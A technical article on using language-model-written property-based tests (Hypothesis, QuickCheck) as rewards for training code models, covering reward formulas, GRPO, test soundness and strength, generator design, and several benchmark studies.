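# Property-based tests written by language models as rewards for code

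## What a property-based test is and how it can score a program

Property-based testing checks software against general rules instead of worked examples. The tester states a property, which is a rule that a program's output must satisfy for every valid input, and a software library runs the program on many random inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Programmers have used the method since 2000, mostly to find bugs in code that people wrote. A more recent use is training language models to write code by trial and error. Each program the model produces needs a score, and a set of properties can provide one even when nobody knows the right output in advance.

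Property-based testing began with QuickCheck, a library of about 300 lines for the functional programming language Haskell. In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) had the tester write each property as an ordinary Haskell function that returns true or false, such as one that checks that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The library called the function on 100 random inputs, a number they admitted was rather arbitrary, and printed the failing input if the function returned false. In *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, MacIver (2015) announced a library that adapted QuickCheck's idea to Python's own testing tools.

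### A test for a sorting function

Here is a complete Hypothesis test for a function `my_sort` that should put a list of integers in ascending order:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # ordered
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)               # same elements
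```

The `@given` line contains the generator (Hypothesis calls it a "strategy"), which draws random inputs. Here it draws lists of integers, including the empty list and lists with negative or repeated numbers. The body runs the function and checks two properties: no element is larger than the one after it, and the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. A property-based test consists of the generator and the check, run on many inputs (100 by default in Hypothesis).

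*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty quicksort. The function takes the first element as a pivot, puts smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and drops any other element equal to the pivot. It sorts lists without repeats correctly. Given [7, -3, 12, 7], it returns [-3, 7, 12], which is in order but missing a 7, so the second assertion fails. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input by looking for simpler lists that still fail. Here it should end at [0, 0], the simplest list with a repeat. Shrinking grew out of a user's addition to QuickCheck. Claessen and Hughes report that Andy Gill, tired of large counterexamples, extended the library to look for smaller ones.

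A small counterexample helps whoever has to fix the program, human or model, but scoring the program requires only knowing that it failed. The Hypothesis documentation shows how to restrict a run to the generating phase, which avoids the extra executions needed to shrink a counterexample.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind any such test as

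$$\forall x \in X:\ pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

where $f$ is the program, $X$ the space of inputs, $P$ the property and $pre$ the precondition that makes an input valid. Sorting has almost no precondition, since the elements only have to be comparable. A function that inserts a number into an ordered list has a real one: the list must be ordered to begin with, and the generator should draw only lists that are.

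Nobody can run $f$ on every $x$, so the test checks $P$ on $n$ draws. One failing draw refutes the claim, while $n$ passing draws are only evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many inputs trigger the bug. If a share $p$ of the inputs trigger it and the draws are independent (a simplification, because Hypothesis steers towards edge cases), all $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 100 draws, that probability is about 37% for an error on one input in a hundred and under 1% for an error on one in twenty. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) reports a consistent result on programs with artificial faults, where 76% of the faults that the tests caught were found within the first 20 inputs. For faults that take longer to find, a generator aimed at the inputs that trigger them probably helps more than a longer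 run.

The more familiar kind of test is the example test, such as `assert my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`, which requires someone to know the exact answer for a given input. That is easy for three numbers, but for the shortest route through a large network it takes a second program that already solves the problem. A property often avoids this because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one, as Claessen and Hughes noted in their first paper. Properties also have an advantage for training. A program can pass a fixed list of examples by memorising the answers, but *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that an implementation cannot be fitted to inputs that the library draws at run time. The drawback is that a property may accept many wrong outputs on every input, whereas an example test accepts only the right output for its one input.

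### From checks to a reward

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it produce answers, scoring them, and making the better-scored ones more likely. The score is the reward. For code the obvious source is execution, and Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, recommend it as the main reward for code generation whenever some trustworthy check of the program's behaviour exists. With example tests, the usual rule is 1 if every output matches the expected output and 0 otherwise. Properties fit the same mould. For a candidate program $f$ (the generated code under evaluation), $K$ properties and $n$ draws, the strict version is

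$$R_{\text{all}}(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_k(x_i, f(x_i)) \text{ holds for every } k \le K,\ i \le n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the lenient version is the share of properties that no draw violates:

$$R_{\text{share}}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[P_k(x_i, f(x_i)) \text{ holds for every } i \le n\big]$$

The lenient version requires splitting the test into one function per property, because Python stops at the first failed assertion and would leave the later properties unchecked. With the two sorting properties, four candidates would score as follows.

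| Candidate program | Ordered | Same elements | $R_{\text{all}}$ | $R_{\text{share}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct sort | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| quicksort that loses repeats | yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| returns its input unchanged | no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| always returns an empty list | yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does not use these numbers directly. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and asks how each compares with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the method first appeared, gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

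$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the four programs in the table are one group. Under the strict reward the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct sort gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about -0.58. (Those figures divide by the group size when computing the deviation. The other common convention gives 1.5 and -0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice.) Under the lenient reward the advantages are exactly the same. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation wipes out the half marks, since all three wrong programs got the same one.

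The two rewards have different effects when no candidate is fully correct. If the correct sort is replaced with a program that always returns [1, 0], which satisfies neither property, every candidate gets a strict reward of 0. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The lenient reward still differs between candidates, but it gives a positive advantage to both the program that returns an empty list and the one that returns its input unchanged.

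That may be part of why partial credit has disappointed in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, once with the all-or-nothing reward and once with the share of tests passed as the reward. With GRPO, their main model learned faster at first with the share reward, but that lead disappeared. On Qwen3-4B the all-or-nothing reward ended ahead, with 46.4% of held-out attempts correct against 44.2%, and on the other two models the difference was 0.3 points or less. Li and colleagues found that a higher pass rate was a poor guide to being close to a correct program, and that partly right answers pulled the model in conflicting directions. A lack of distinct scores was not the problem, since most groups that gave any signal contained three or more. The study used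 example tests, and a handful of properties gives a coarser score than dozens of examples, so there is little reason to expect rewarding the share of properties passed to work better.

Some rewards give partial credit to programs that fall short of passing property-based tests. *Option-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write code for unfamiliar software libraries. It gives 0 to a program that does not parse, 0.1 if it parses but its imports fail, 0.3 for a runtime error, 0.5 if it runs and returns nothing, 0.7 if the output has the expected type, and 1.0 only if it passes the property-based tests. A tool derives those tests from the library's type annotations and source code. The intermediate scores reward a struggling model for partial progress, though on the sorting task a program that returns an empty list would already score 0.7.

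### Good tests, bad tests and wrong scores

All of this assumes that the tests themselves are right. Small changes to the sorting test show how they can go wrong.

A valid test runs without errors other than failed property checks. If the generator drew lists that mix integers with text, Python could not compare the elements, a correct sort would crash, and the test would be invalid. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, ran each test function 1,000 times and counted it as valid only if no run raised such an error. When a test is used to score programs, a crash may also be the candidate's fault, and a candidate that crashes on a valid input should score zero. The crash counts against the test only if a correct program would crash too. If there is a reference solution, a program that the tester takes to be correct, running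 it is one way to check.

A property is sound if every correct program satisfies it on every valid input. Changing `<=` to `<` in the first assertion makes it unsound, because a correct sort turns [0, 0] into [0, 0], which is not strictly increasing. A language model that wrote the stricter rule when the specification didn't imply it would have hallucinated a property. Testing can miss this error if the generator rarely repeats a number, since the strict rule holds on every list without repeats. Soundness also depends on the specification. If the task were to sort the list and remove duplicates, `<` would be sound and the check for the same elements would be unsound.

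It is easy to write a property that is sound but nearly useless, such as the rule that the output is a list. A strong property is one that many wrong programs violate. A common way to measure strength is to run the test on mutants, which are deliberately broken versions of a program, and count how many it catches. The ordering check by itself accepts the quicksort that loses repeats and a function that always returns an empty list. The check for the same elements by itself accepts a function that returns its input unchanged. Together they leave exactly one acceptable output for each list of integers, which is as strong as properties get. Few tasks are this easy to specify completely. For example, requiring that the factors multiply back to the original number does not fully describe factorisation, because a program can pass by returning the number itself.

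The generator matters as much as the assertion. Vikram and colleagues give a sorting test whose generator produces only non-empty lists, so the test misses a sort that fails on the empty list.

The weakest properties are vacuous, meaning that almost any program satisfies them or that their check effectively never runs. Almost any program that returns a list satisfies "the output is a list", for example, and an ordering check inside `if len(xs) > 10000:` would effectively never run because ordinary generated lists are much shorter than that. Claessen and Hughes described a milder case when testing insertion into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, and QuickCheck reported 100 passes. But only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element, because short lists are far more likely to be in order by chance. They fixed this by using a generator that builds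 ordered lists directly.

When the tests serve as a reward, these faults lead to two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails the tests, because a property is unsound or a generator draws invalid inputs. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes, because the properties are weak or vacuous or because none of the inputs drawn triggered the bug. Neither error is rare, even when a careful model writes the tests. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 distinct failures from tests written by an agent running Claude Opus 5, and only 9 were real faults in the program. The strict reward is especially prone to false rejection, since a single unsound property is enough to give a correct program 0, however many sound ones it satisfies.

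### Why a language model writes the tests

The reason to accept these risks is that few programmers have written properties themselves. Vikram and colleagues found in 2023 that only 222 of about 180,000 packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed Hypothesis as a dependency. That undercounts its use, since a project can test with Hypothesis without declaring it there, but the public stock of tests is still small. *FVSpec* (2026) collected 54,345 property-based tests from public code. Removing duplicates left 8,314, from 497 repositories. Vikram and colleagues point to interviews in which professional developers said that random generators are tedious to write and that it is hard to think of properties that test the code meaningfully.

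The shortage is worse for training, because existing tests belong to particular libraries and a training run needs checks for thousands of separate problems. Li and colleagues used 3,521 problems, all with example tests, but a new problem often comes as prose with no trusted answers. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) starts from that situation, since the standard reward cannot be computed without trusted expected outputs.

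Most tasks do come with prose, such as problem statements, manuals and code comments, and many of the sentences in it amount to properties. For example, numpy's documentation states that the result of a cumulative sum has the same size as the input. Researchers have built tools to extract such rules for more than two decades, but as Naziri and colleagues observe, each tool handles one kind of source and one class of programs, and has to be rebuilt for any other. A language model can read any of these sources and write both the generator and the check. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the tests cost about $2.20 per documented feature with Claude Opus 5 and under five cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model.

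## Getting a language model to state the properties

The simplest way to get properties from a language model is to give it a function's documentation and ask for a test. Vikram and colleagues did this in their 2023 study with a prompting procedure called Proptest-AI. Its single-prompt version tells the model it is an expert Python programmer and supplies the web documentation of one library function. The model has to explain how it would generate inputs and which properties it would check, then write one Hypothesis test. The prompt ends with import lines, an empty function signature and a sample test to imitate.

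For numpy's cumulative sum, GPT-4 turned three statements in the documentation into assertions about the output's shape, size and last element. But the test as printed draws `a` as a Python list and then reads `a.ndim`, which lists don't have, so it crashes before calling numpy. Proptest-AI never runs the tests that the model writes, so its procedure would not catch this error.

In the two-stage version, the model is first prompted for at most five properties of the output, in plain English, and then, in the same conversation, for a separate test function for each property. All three models in the study did better this way. With GPT-4, the share of test functions that ran cleanly and passed on the library rose from 25% to 42%, probably because, as Vikram and colleagues suggest, shorter functions that check one thing are easier to get right. The split also helps when the tests are used as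 a reward, because whoever screens them can compare the plain-English list with the specification before any code exists, and can later delete one false property and keep the rest.

Maaz's group gave the whole job to a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. Agentic-PBT, which Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe, is a long prompt that takes the agent through six steps:

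1. Work out whether the target is a function, a file or a module.
2. Read its signature, documentation and source code.
3. Propose properties, and read the code that calls the target to learn which inputs it expects.
4. Write Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
5. Run the tests. If a failure looks like a false alarm, return to step 4 and change the test. If a test passes, check that it really exercises the property.
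6. Report the remaining failures as bugs.

To decide whether a failure is a false alarm, the agent checks whether it can reproduce the failure, whether real callers could pass such an input, and whether the code was ever claimed to have the property. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave out some valid inputs rather than generate invalid ones.

Running the tests should remove mistakes like `a.ndim`, and reading the callers can reveal undocumented preconditions. The loop may also produce fewer false alarms. Naziri and colleagues judged 9 of 30 failures from the agent's tests to be real faults, compared with 4 of 30 with the two-stage prompt, but these samples are too small to confirm a difference.

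Agentic-PBT was designed to find bugs in established libraries, and two of its features become risky when the target is a candidate program. First, the agent's prompt includes the instruction to "only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have", but a candidate's comments and docstrings come from the same model as its bugs. Second, the revision step can remove the input that exposes a fault. Naziri and colleagues found that the agent reported a failure for one kind of call to the PyTorch function `torch.fft.ifftshift`, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Someone looking for bugs can still read the report, but a reward uses only the final test. It is therefore safer to run the loop against a reference solution, where a failure nearly always means a bad test, and to freeze the tests before scoring any candidate.

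### Families of properties

Agentic-PBT's prompt lists patterns for the agent to look for, since "write some properties" gives a model little to go on. Most useful properties belong to one of five families, shown here with one line of code each:

```python
assert len(remove_duplicates(xs)) <= len(xs)      # invariant
assert decode(encode(s)) == s                     # round trip
assert my_sort(xs[::-1]) == my_sort(xs)           # metamorphic relation
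assert my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)                  # another implementation
assert isqrt(n)**2 <= n < (isqrt(n) + 1)**2       # full postcondition
```

An invariant is a condition that every output must meet. Even a simple one can find a real bug. Agentic-PBT checked that numpy's sampler for the Wald distribution, whose values are never negative, returns no negative numbers. The sampler returned some for very large means, and numpy's maintainers merged a fix. But invariants are often weak. One example in Agentic-PBT's own prompt, `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, accepts the quicksort that loses repeated elements, because a set ignores repeats.

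A round-trip test applies an operation and then its inverse, and checks that the result matches the original input. The agent found a bug in an Amazon library function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Merging the chunks should have restored the dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly. Round-trip tests can miss errors that cancel out. If `encode` and `decode` both return their input unchanged, for example, the test passes. Having the candidate write only one of the two functions, and using a trusted version of the other, mostly prevents this.

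Metamorphic relations compare two runs of a program whose inputs differ in a known way, so the test doesn't need the right answer for either run. For example, reversing a list shouldn't change its sorted version, and sin(π − x) should equal sin(x). These relations are useful for programs with no single right output. Naziri and colleagues describe tests of language-model servers that check that a response stays the same whatever other requests the server is handling. However, a sorting function that always returns an empty list also satisfies the relation in the code above, even though it is wrong.

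Comparing a program with another implementation checks the whole output, but the check is only as good as that implementation. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review, ranks such comparisons by independence. A separately developed reference comes first, then a comparison among existing programs, then agreement among several programs written by the same model. The ranking is conceptual and not based on measured error rates. Agreement among one model's programs is tempting as a reward because it only requires more samples, but those programs can share a misreading of the task. If a trusted program already solves the whole task, other properties add little, but more often a trusted program exists for only part of it. For example, Agentic-PBT compared a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB with Python's `str.replace` and found that the ArangoDB function returned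 null for an empty string.

A full postcondition accepts all correct outputs and no others. For the integer square root, exactly one integer `r` satisfies `r*r <= n < (r+1)*(r+1)` for each non-negative `n`, so the test doesn't need a second implementation to compare against. A full postcondition is the best property for a reward when a model can write one, because a wrong program can pass only if the generator never draws an input that triggers its bug.

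Asking a model for postconditions before tests seems to help it catch bugs. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Gemini 3 Flash wrote down what each function requires beforehand and guarantees afterwards, including its error handling and side effects, and then wrote ordinary unit tests. On 90 past bugs at Google, this agent caught 63.2% within five runs, 9.8 percentage points more than an agent that wrote tests directly. When the written conditions included the one that the bug violated, the tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases, against 19.4% otherwise. Part of that gap may arise because some bugs are easier both to describe and to trigger.

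### What the model may see

A language model that sees the candidate program may write properties that describe what the code does, including its bugs. Properties written from the specification alone cannot depend on the candidate program. Property-Generated Solver, a system from 2025, uses one model to write programs and another to derive properties from the problem description.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how having faulty code in the conversation affects the tests a model writes. They collected wrong programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for tasks from three Python benchmarks. They left out the most obviously broken programs, then had the models write tests. A test suite counted as catching a fault if one of its tests failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.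 The models caught 25% of the faults when they worked from the task description in a fresh conversation, but about 14% when they were asked for tests in the conversation that already contained the faulty program.

Adding the faulty code to the description in a fresh conversation also lowered the detection rate, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. With the code included, leaving out the description changed the rate by only 2 points on average. Deliberately vague descriptions alone still led to a higher detection rate than the description and code together.

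Prompting the model to reason first, or to check its own tests afterwards, did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with a self-checking prompt, but these caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. The tests still reached the faulty lines, since line coverage differed by at most about half a point whether or not the model saw the code alongside the description. Most likely, the tests ran the faulty code and then asserted that its wrong answer was correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also describes models mistaking the fault in a buggy program for the intended result.

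In a reward, a test that treats a fault as correct behavior is worse than one that misses the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected small faults into 145 past code changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite. As part of a reward, a test from the larger group would favor the faulty code over the correct code. Their procedure made such tests more likely because it kept revising each test until it passed on the code the model saw. Agentic-PBT's revision step creates a similar but weaker pressure.

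Both studies used ordinary tests. Properties may be somewhat less likely to inherit errors from the code, since an error on one odd input rarely looks like a general rule. Still, *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of properties inheriting errors. The study tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent wrote its properties from the requirements before opening the code, then used the code to look for inputs that might break them. It could add properties then, but it still judged correctness by the requirements. Another agent, adapted from Agentic-PBT, saw only the code. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

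The requirements for a chat application let a member with the right permission remove anyone who does not outrank them. The program implemented this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the remove button and once to carry out the removal, and the two copies disagreed about members of equal rank. Two agents, only one of which had the requirements, both noticed the conflict. The agent without the requirements proposed changing the correct copy to match the wrong one.

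Together the two agents found 169 distinct bugs, according to a third agent, also running Claude Opus 5, that reviewed the failures without knowing which agent had produced them. Both found 70 of these, the requirements-first agent alone found 56, and the code-only agent alone found 43. So reading the code reveals bugs that working from the requirements misses, but about half of those 43 involved malformed or out-of-range input, and a reward should not penalise behaviour that the task never specified. The results were much closer on a benchmark of established Python libraries, where both agents received the documentation and found 88% and 85% of the injected bugs, mostly the same ones.

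When the specification is thin, a model that can't see the code may write tests for requirements that don't exist. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote property-based tests from short task descriptions and caught 28 of 30 faulty programs. But 2 of its 15 sets of tests rejected the reference solution, because they required a Roman-numeral parser to refuse "IIII", while the full specification forbade only invalid characters. When a model was given that specification as a list of rules and wrote one example test per rule, it caught all 30 and added no requirements of its own. It caught only 6 when the rules about invalid input were deleted. When the model instead planned its own list of cases from the short description, it caught 2. Completing the specification therefore looks more worthwhile than refining the prompt.

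The agent that Tufano and colleagues tested worked from correct code, the repaired version of each program, and did well. A reference solution could help in the same way, but it also contains choices that the task leaves open. If several routes through a network are equally short and the reference always returns the alphabetically first, a model that reads it may write a property that requires that route. Writing the properties from the specification and using the reference only to check them avoids this.

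### What models write in practice

Writing from specifications works only if specifications contain enough properties. The multi-domain study by Naziri and colleagues, from October 2026, suggests that documentation often does. They ran Agentic-PBT and the two-stage version of Proptest-AI on ten programs in five domains:

- the deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch
- the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB
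- the system programs OpenSSH and cronie, a job scheduler
- the compilers GCC and Clang
- vLLM and SGLang, which serve language models

Earlier evaluations of the two procedures covered only Python libraries. In this study, many inputs were database queries, configuration files or whole C programs. The databases, system programs and compilers also needed a harness, which is code that starts the program and returns its output. Each harness took about half an hour to write with a model's help. The study sampled 30 documented features per program and ran both procedures with Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

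With Opus 5, the agent wrote 2,352 tests and Proptest-AI's two-stage prompt produced 6,853, at about the same total cost. The agent's tests reached more branches in seven of the ten programs with Opus 5 and in all ten with GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent could read the code and run its tests, while Proptest-AI had only the documentation and a description of the harness. Even so, with Opus 5, neither procedure led by more than 9% on the six programs that needed a harness, and the agent's large leads all came on the four programs that tests call directly from Python.

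Naziri and colleagues then had a model classify 500 of the agent's tests by where the property came from and what the main check did. The property came from documentation in 78% of cases and from code in 14%, except in the language-model servers, where the shares were 56% and 38%. Much of the documentation was inside the programs, however. Docstrings and printed messages were the source for 41% of all tests, and separate files were the source for 37%. When the program being tested is a candidate solution, the task statement has to supply the information that a library's docstrings would.

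| Main check in the test | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| a condition on one outcome | 54% |
| a metamorphic relation between two runs | 21.3% |
| comparison with another implementation | 19.3% |
| a round trip | 3.5% |
| only that the program does not crash | 1.5% |

Most tests in the first row check invariants, but some compute the full expected output. For cronie, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's scheduling rules and compared the program's job times with the model's. Tests of the deep learning libraries often compared results with NumPy, while tests of system software relied on equivalences in the manuals, such as `@weekly` meaning the same as `0 0 * * 0`. All these shares are approximate. A second model that labelled 100 of the tests agreed with the first on the kind of check 82% of the time and on the source 75%.

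The properties also found real bugs. In a separate campaign over 742 features, Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had made independently after the model's training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, with 68 still awaiting an answer. The low rejection rate is weak evidence that the raw tests were accurate, because a model first discarded likely false alarms and the researchers checked each remaining bug by hand before reporting it. The types of bug are more relevant to using the properties as a reward. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results, which a check for crashes alone would have missed.

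Some documented properties were hard to check because the program's output did not show the relevant behaviour. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not report how it read a given line. The agent worked around this by using cronie's unrelated limit of 1,000 settings. Its test writes 1,000 settings and then adds the line in question, so an error means that cronie read the line as a setting. Naziri and colleagues suggest giving the model this kind of knowledge in the prompt, or adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, but they tried neither.

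The same problem can arise in a small programming task. A specification may require a stable sort, one that keeps equal elements in their original order. A test can't check this on a list of plain integers, because two 7s look the same. It can check the property only if the generator produces something like labelled pairs, which the program sorts by their first entry.

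## Getting a language model to write the input generator

A correct property catches a bug only if the generator produces an input that exposes it. Suppose a shop's discount should start at 100 items and a candidate program starts it at 101. The two rules differ only for an order of exactly 100 items. If the generator never produces 100, the program passes every check and gets the full reward, however good the assertion is.

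The chance that $n$ draws include at least one such input, $1-(1-p)^n$, shrinks with the share $p$ of draws that trigger the fault:

| Share of draws that trigger the fault | 100 draws | 200 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

If a fault appears on one draw in a thousand, going from 200 draws to 1,000 raises the chance of finding it from 18% to 63%, but every test then takes five times as much computation. A generator that produces the triggering inputs ten times as often raises the chance to 87% with the original 200 draws. The table is only a guide, because it assumes independent draws and Hypothesis favours edge cases. For example, Hypothesis sometimes picks strings from a built-in list of awkward constants, and its changelog records the addition of `__proto__`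 to that list.

### How well models aim their generators

Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench to measure this skill. They injected 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries to make 100 problems. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library's existing tests still pass. An agent gets the faulty library, its documentation and those tests, and has an hour to write a file of new tests.

The benchmark scores each bug separately. It runs every test function on the faulty library, repairs that one bug, and runs the functions again. The agent has found the bug if at least one function fails before the repair and passes after it. Recall is the share of a problem's bugs that the agent finds, averaged over the problems.

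The bugs have three levels of difficulty. The 87 bugs at the first level need at most one condition on the input, such as a range of values. The 184 at the second need several conditions at once, and the 94 at the third appear only across several calls or runs. The original eight models had an average recall of 66%, 60% and 51% on the three levels.

Each model wrote tests under two prompts. The open-ended prompt asks for a test that fails on the current library and doesn't mention Hypothesis or property-based testing. The property prompt requires Hypothesis with 200 draws per test, lists kinds of properties to look for, and asks for at least five test functions that cover the documentation.

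| Model | Recall, property prompt | Recall, open-ended prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% | -3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% | +22.9 |
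| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% | -8.0 |

Jing and colleagues added Opus 4.8 after the other eight models. Its recall with the property prompt is not significantly different from Sonnet 4.6's, and running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gave 78.6%. They report no results for newer models. Naziri and colleagues used the later Opus 5, but on other programs and with other measures, so it is still unclear how much newer models have improved at this task.

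Opus 4.8's 39.3% is the odd figure. Under the open-ended prompt, the model typically wrote two test functions and stopped once it exposed one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of problems but every bug in only 12%. The gap between the prompts therefore partly reflects how thoroughly a model answers a vague request.

To find out which part of the property prompt helps, Jing and colleagues wrote a shorter version. It keeps the framework instructions (use Hypothesis, work from the documentation, cover the specification instead of hunting for one bug) and drops the list of property kinds, the target of five functions and the step-by-step template. These are the recall figures on the problems that each model attempted under all three prompts:

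| Model | Open-ended | Framework only | Full property prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

Opus 4.8's whole gain came from the framework instructions. The most likely cause is the instruction to cover the specification, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of using Hypothesis. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained from both parts. DeepSeek's drop in the middle column is mostly an artefact, since 22% of those runs produced no test file and scored zero. On the 42 problems where it always produced a file, its recall rose from 59.3% to 62.2% to 71.3%. Someone who wants tests for a reward should therefore ask for coverage of the whole specification, and add the list of property kinds if the model is weaker.

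A candidate program's ordinary mistakes are probably easier to catch than the bugs in this benchmark, because Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned any problem that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 solved completely. But the agent loses no points for a test that fails both before and after the repair. Recall here is therefore evidence only about a reward's false acceptances, since a file could find every bug and still contain an unsound property that would reject every correct program.

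### Generators that miss the fault

Jing and colleagues also sorted 160 failures under the property prompt, 20 for each of the original eight models, with a set of fixed rules applied to the test code. In 31% the test used `assume()` to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31% the generator's range of values missed them. (Under the open-ended prompt, most failures were wrong expected values instead.)

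The Hypothesis function `assume()` abandons a test case when a condition is false. Its proper use is to skip inputs that break the precondition, but models sometimes use it to skip inputs that merely look awkward. Sonnet 4.6 wrote `assume(query not in sl)` in a test of a sorted list, but the bug was in looking up values already in the list. GLM 5.1 made this kind of mistake in 75% of its sampled failures.

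The same mistake can occur in a smaller task. The function `position(xs, q)` should return the first place where `q` can be inserted into the ordered list `xs` without breaking the order.

```python
# Before: discards every query that is already in the list
@given(st.lists(st.integers()).map(sorted), st.integers())
def test_position(xs, q):
    assume(q not in xs)
    i = position(xs, q)
    assert all(x < q for x in xs[:i]) and all(x >= q for x in xs[i:])

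# After: takes about half of the queries from the list itself
@st.composite
def list_and_query(draw):
    xs = sorted(draw(st.lists(st.integers())))
    anywhere = st.integers()
    q = draw((st.sampled_from(xs) | anywhere) if xs else anywhere)
    return xs, q
```

A candidate that returns the last suitable place instead of the first is wrong only when `q` is already in the list. The `assume()` line excludes those inputs, so the candidate passes every time. Deleting the line would help only a little, because a separately drawn integer seldom matches one in the list. The second generator makes matches common, and the assertion can stay as it is.

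Jing and colleagues suggest warning the model in the prompt that suspicious-looking inputs are the ones that expose bugs. They expect the warning to fix many of these failures but haven't tried it.

A generator that draws from the wrong range may miss the inputs that trigger a bug. In one example, the model wrote `st.integers()`, which sets no bounds, when only a number from 32,768 to 65,535 would trigger the bug.

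```python
# Before: very rarely lands between 32,768 and 65,535
n = st.integers()

# After: mixes the documented limits, the narrow range and everything else
n = st.one_of(
    st.sampled_from([0, 32767, 32768, 65535, 65536]),
    st.integers(min_value=32768, max_value=65535),
    st.integers(),
)
```

A program that stores numbers in two bytes but wrongly reserves one bit for the sign would fail on values from 32,768 to 65,535. The language model can't predict this bug, but it can write a generator that targets limits stated in the specification, such as the two-byte size. The generator should also draw some inputs from `st.integers()`, because inputs from the narrow range alone would miss every fault outside it.

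A generator can also miss a bug because it rarely or never produces the input that exposes it. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a generator that drew an unrestricted integer as the time at which to check a cache, but the bug appeared only at the second an entry expired. Drawing the expiry time first and then adding -1, 0 or 1 at random would hit that second in a third of the draws. The same model restricted a text generator to letters, digits, punctuation, symbols and spaces, so it could not produce the control characters that the bug involved.

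Newer models can do this well. In an example from Naziri and colleagues, an agent running Opus 5 wrote a test for a PostgreSQL function that returns a value from the rows around a given row. The test's generator draws sort keys from only five numbers and NULL, so rows often tie. The test failed on a case with two tied rows, which keys drawn from all integers would rarely have produced.

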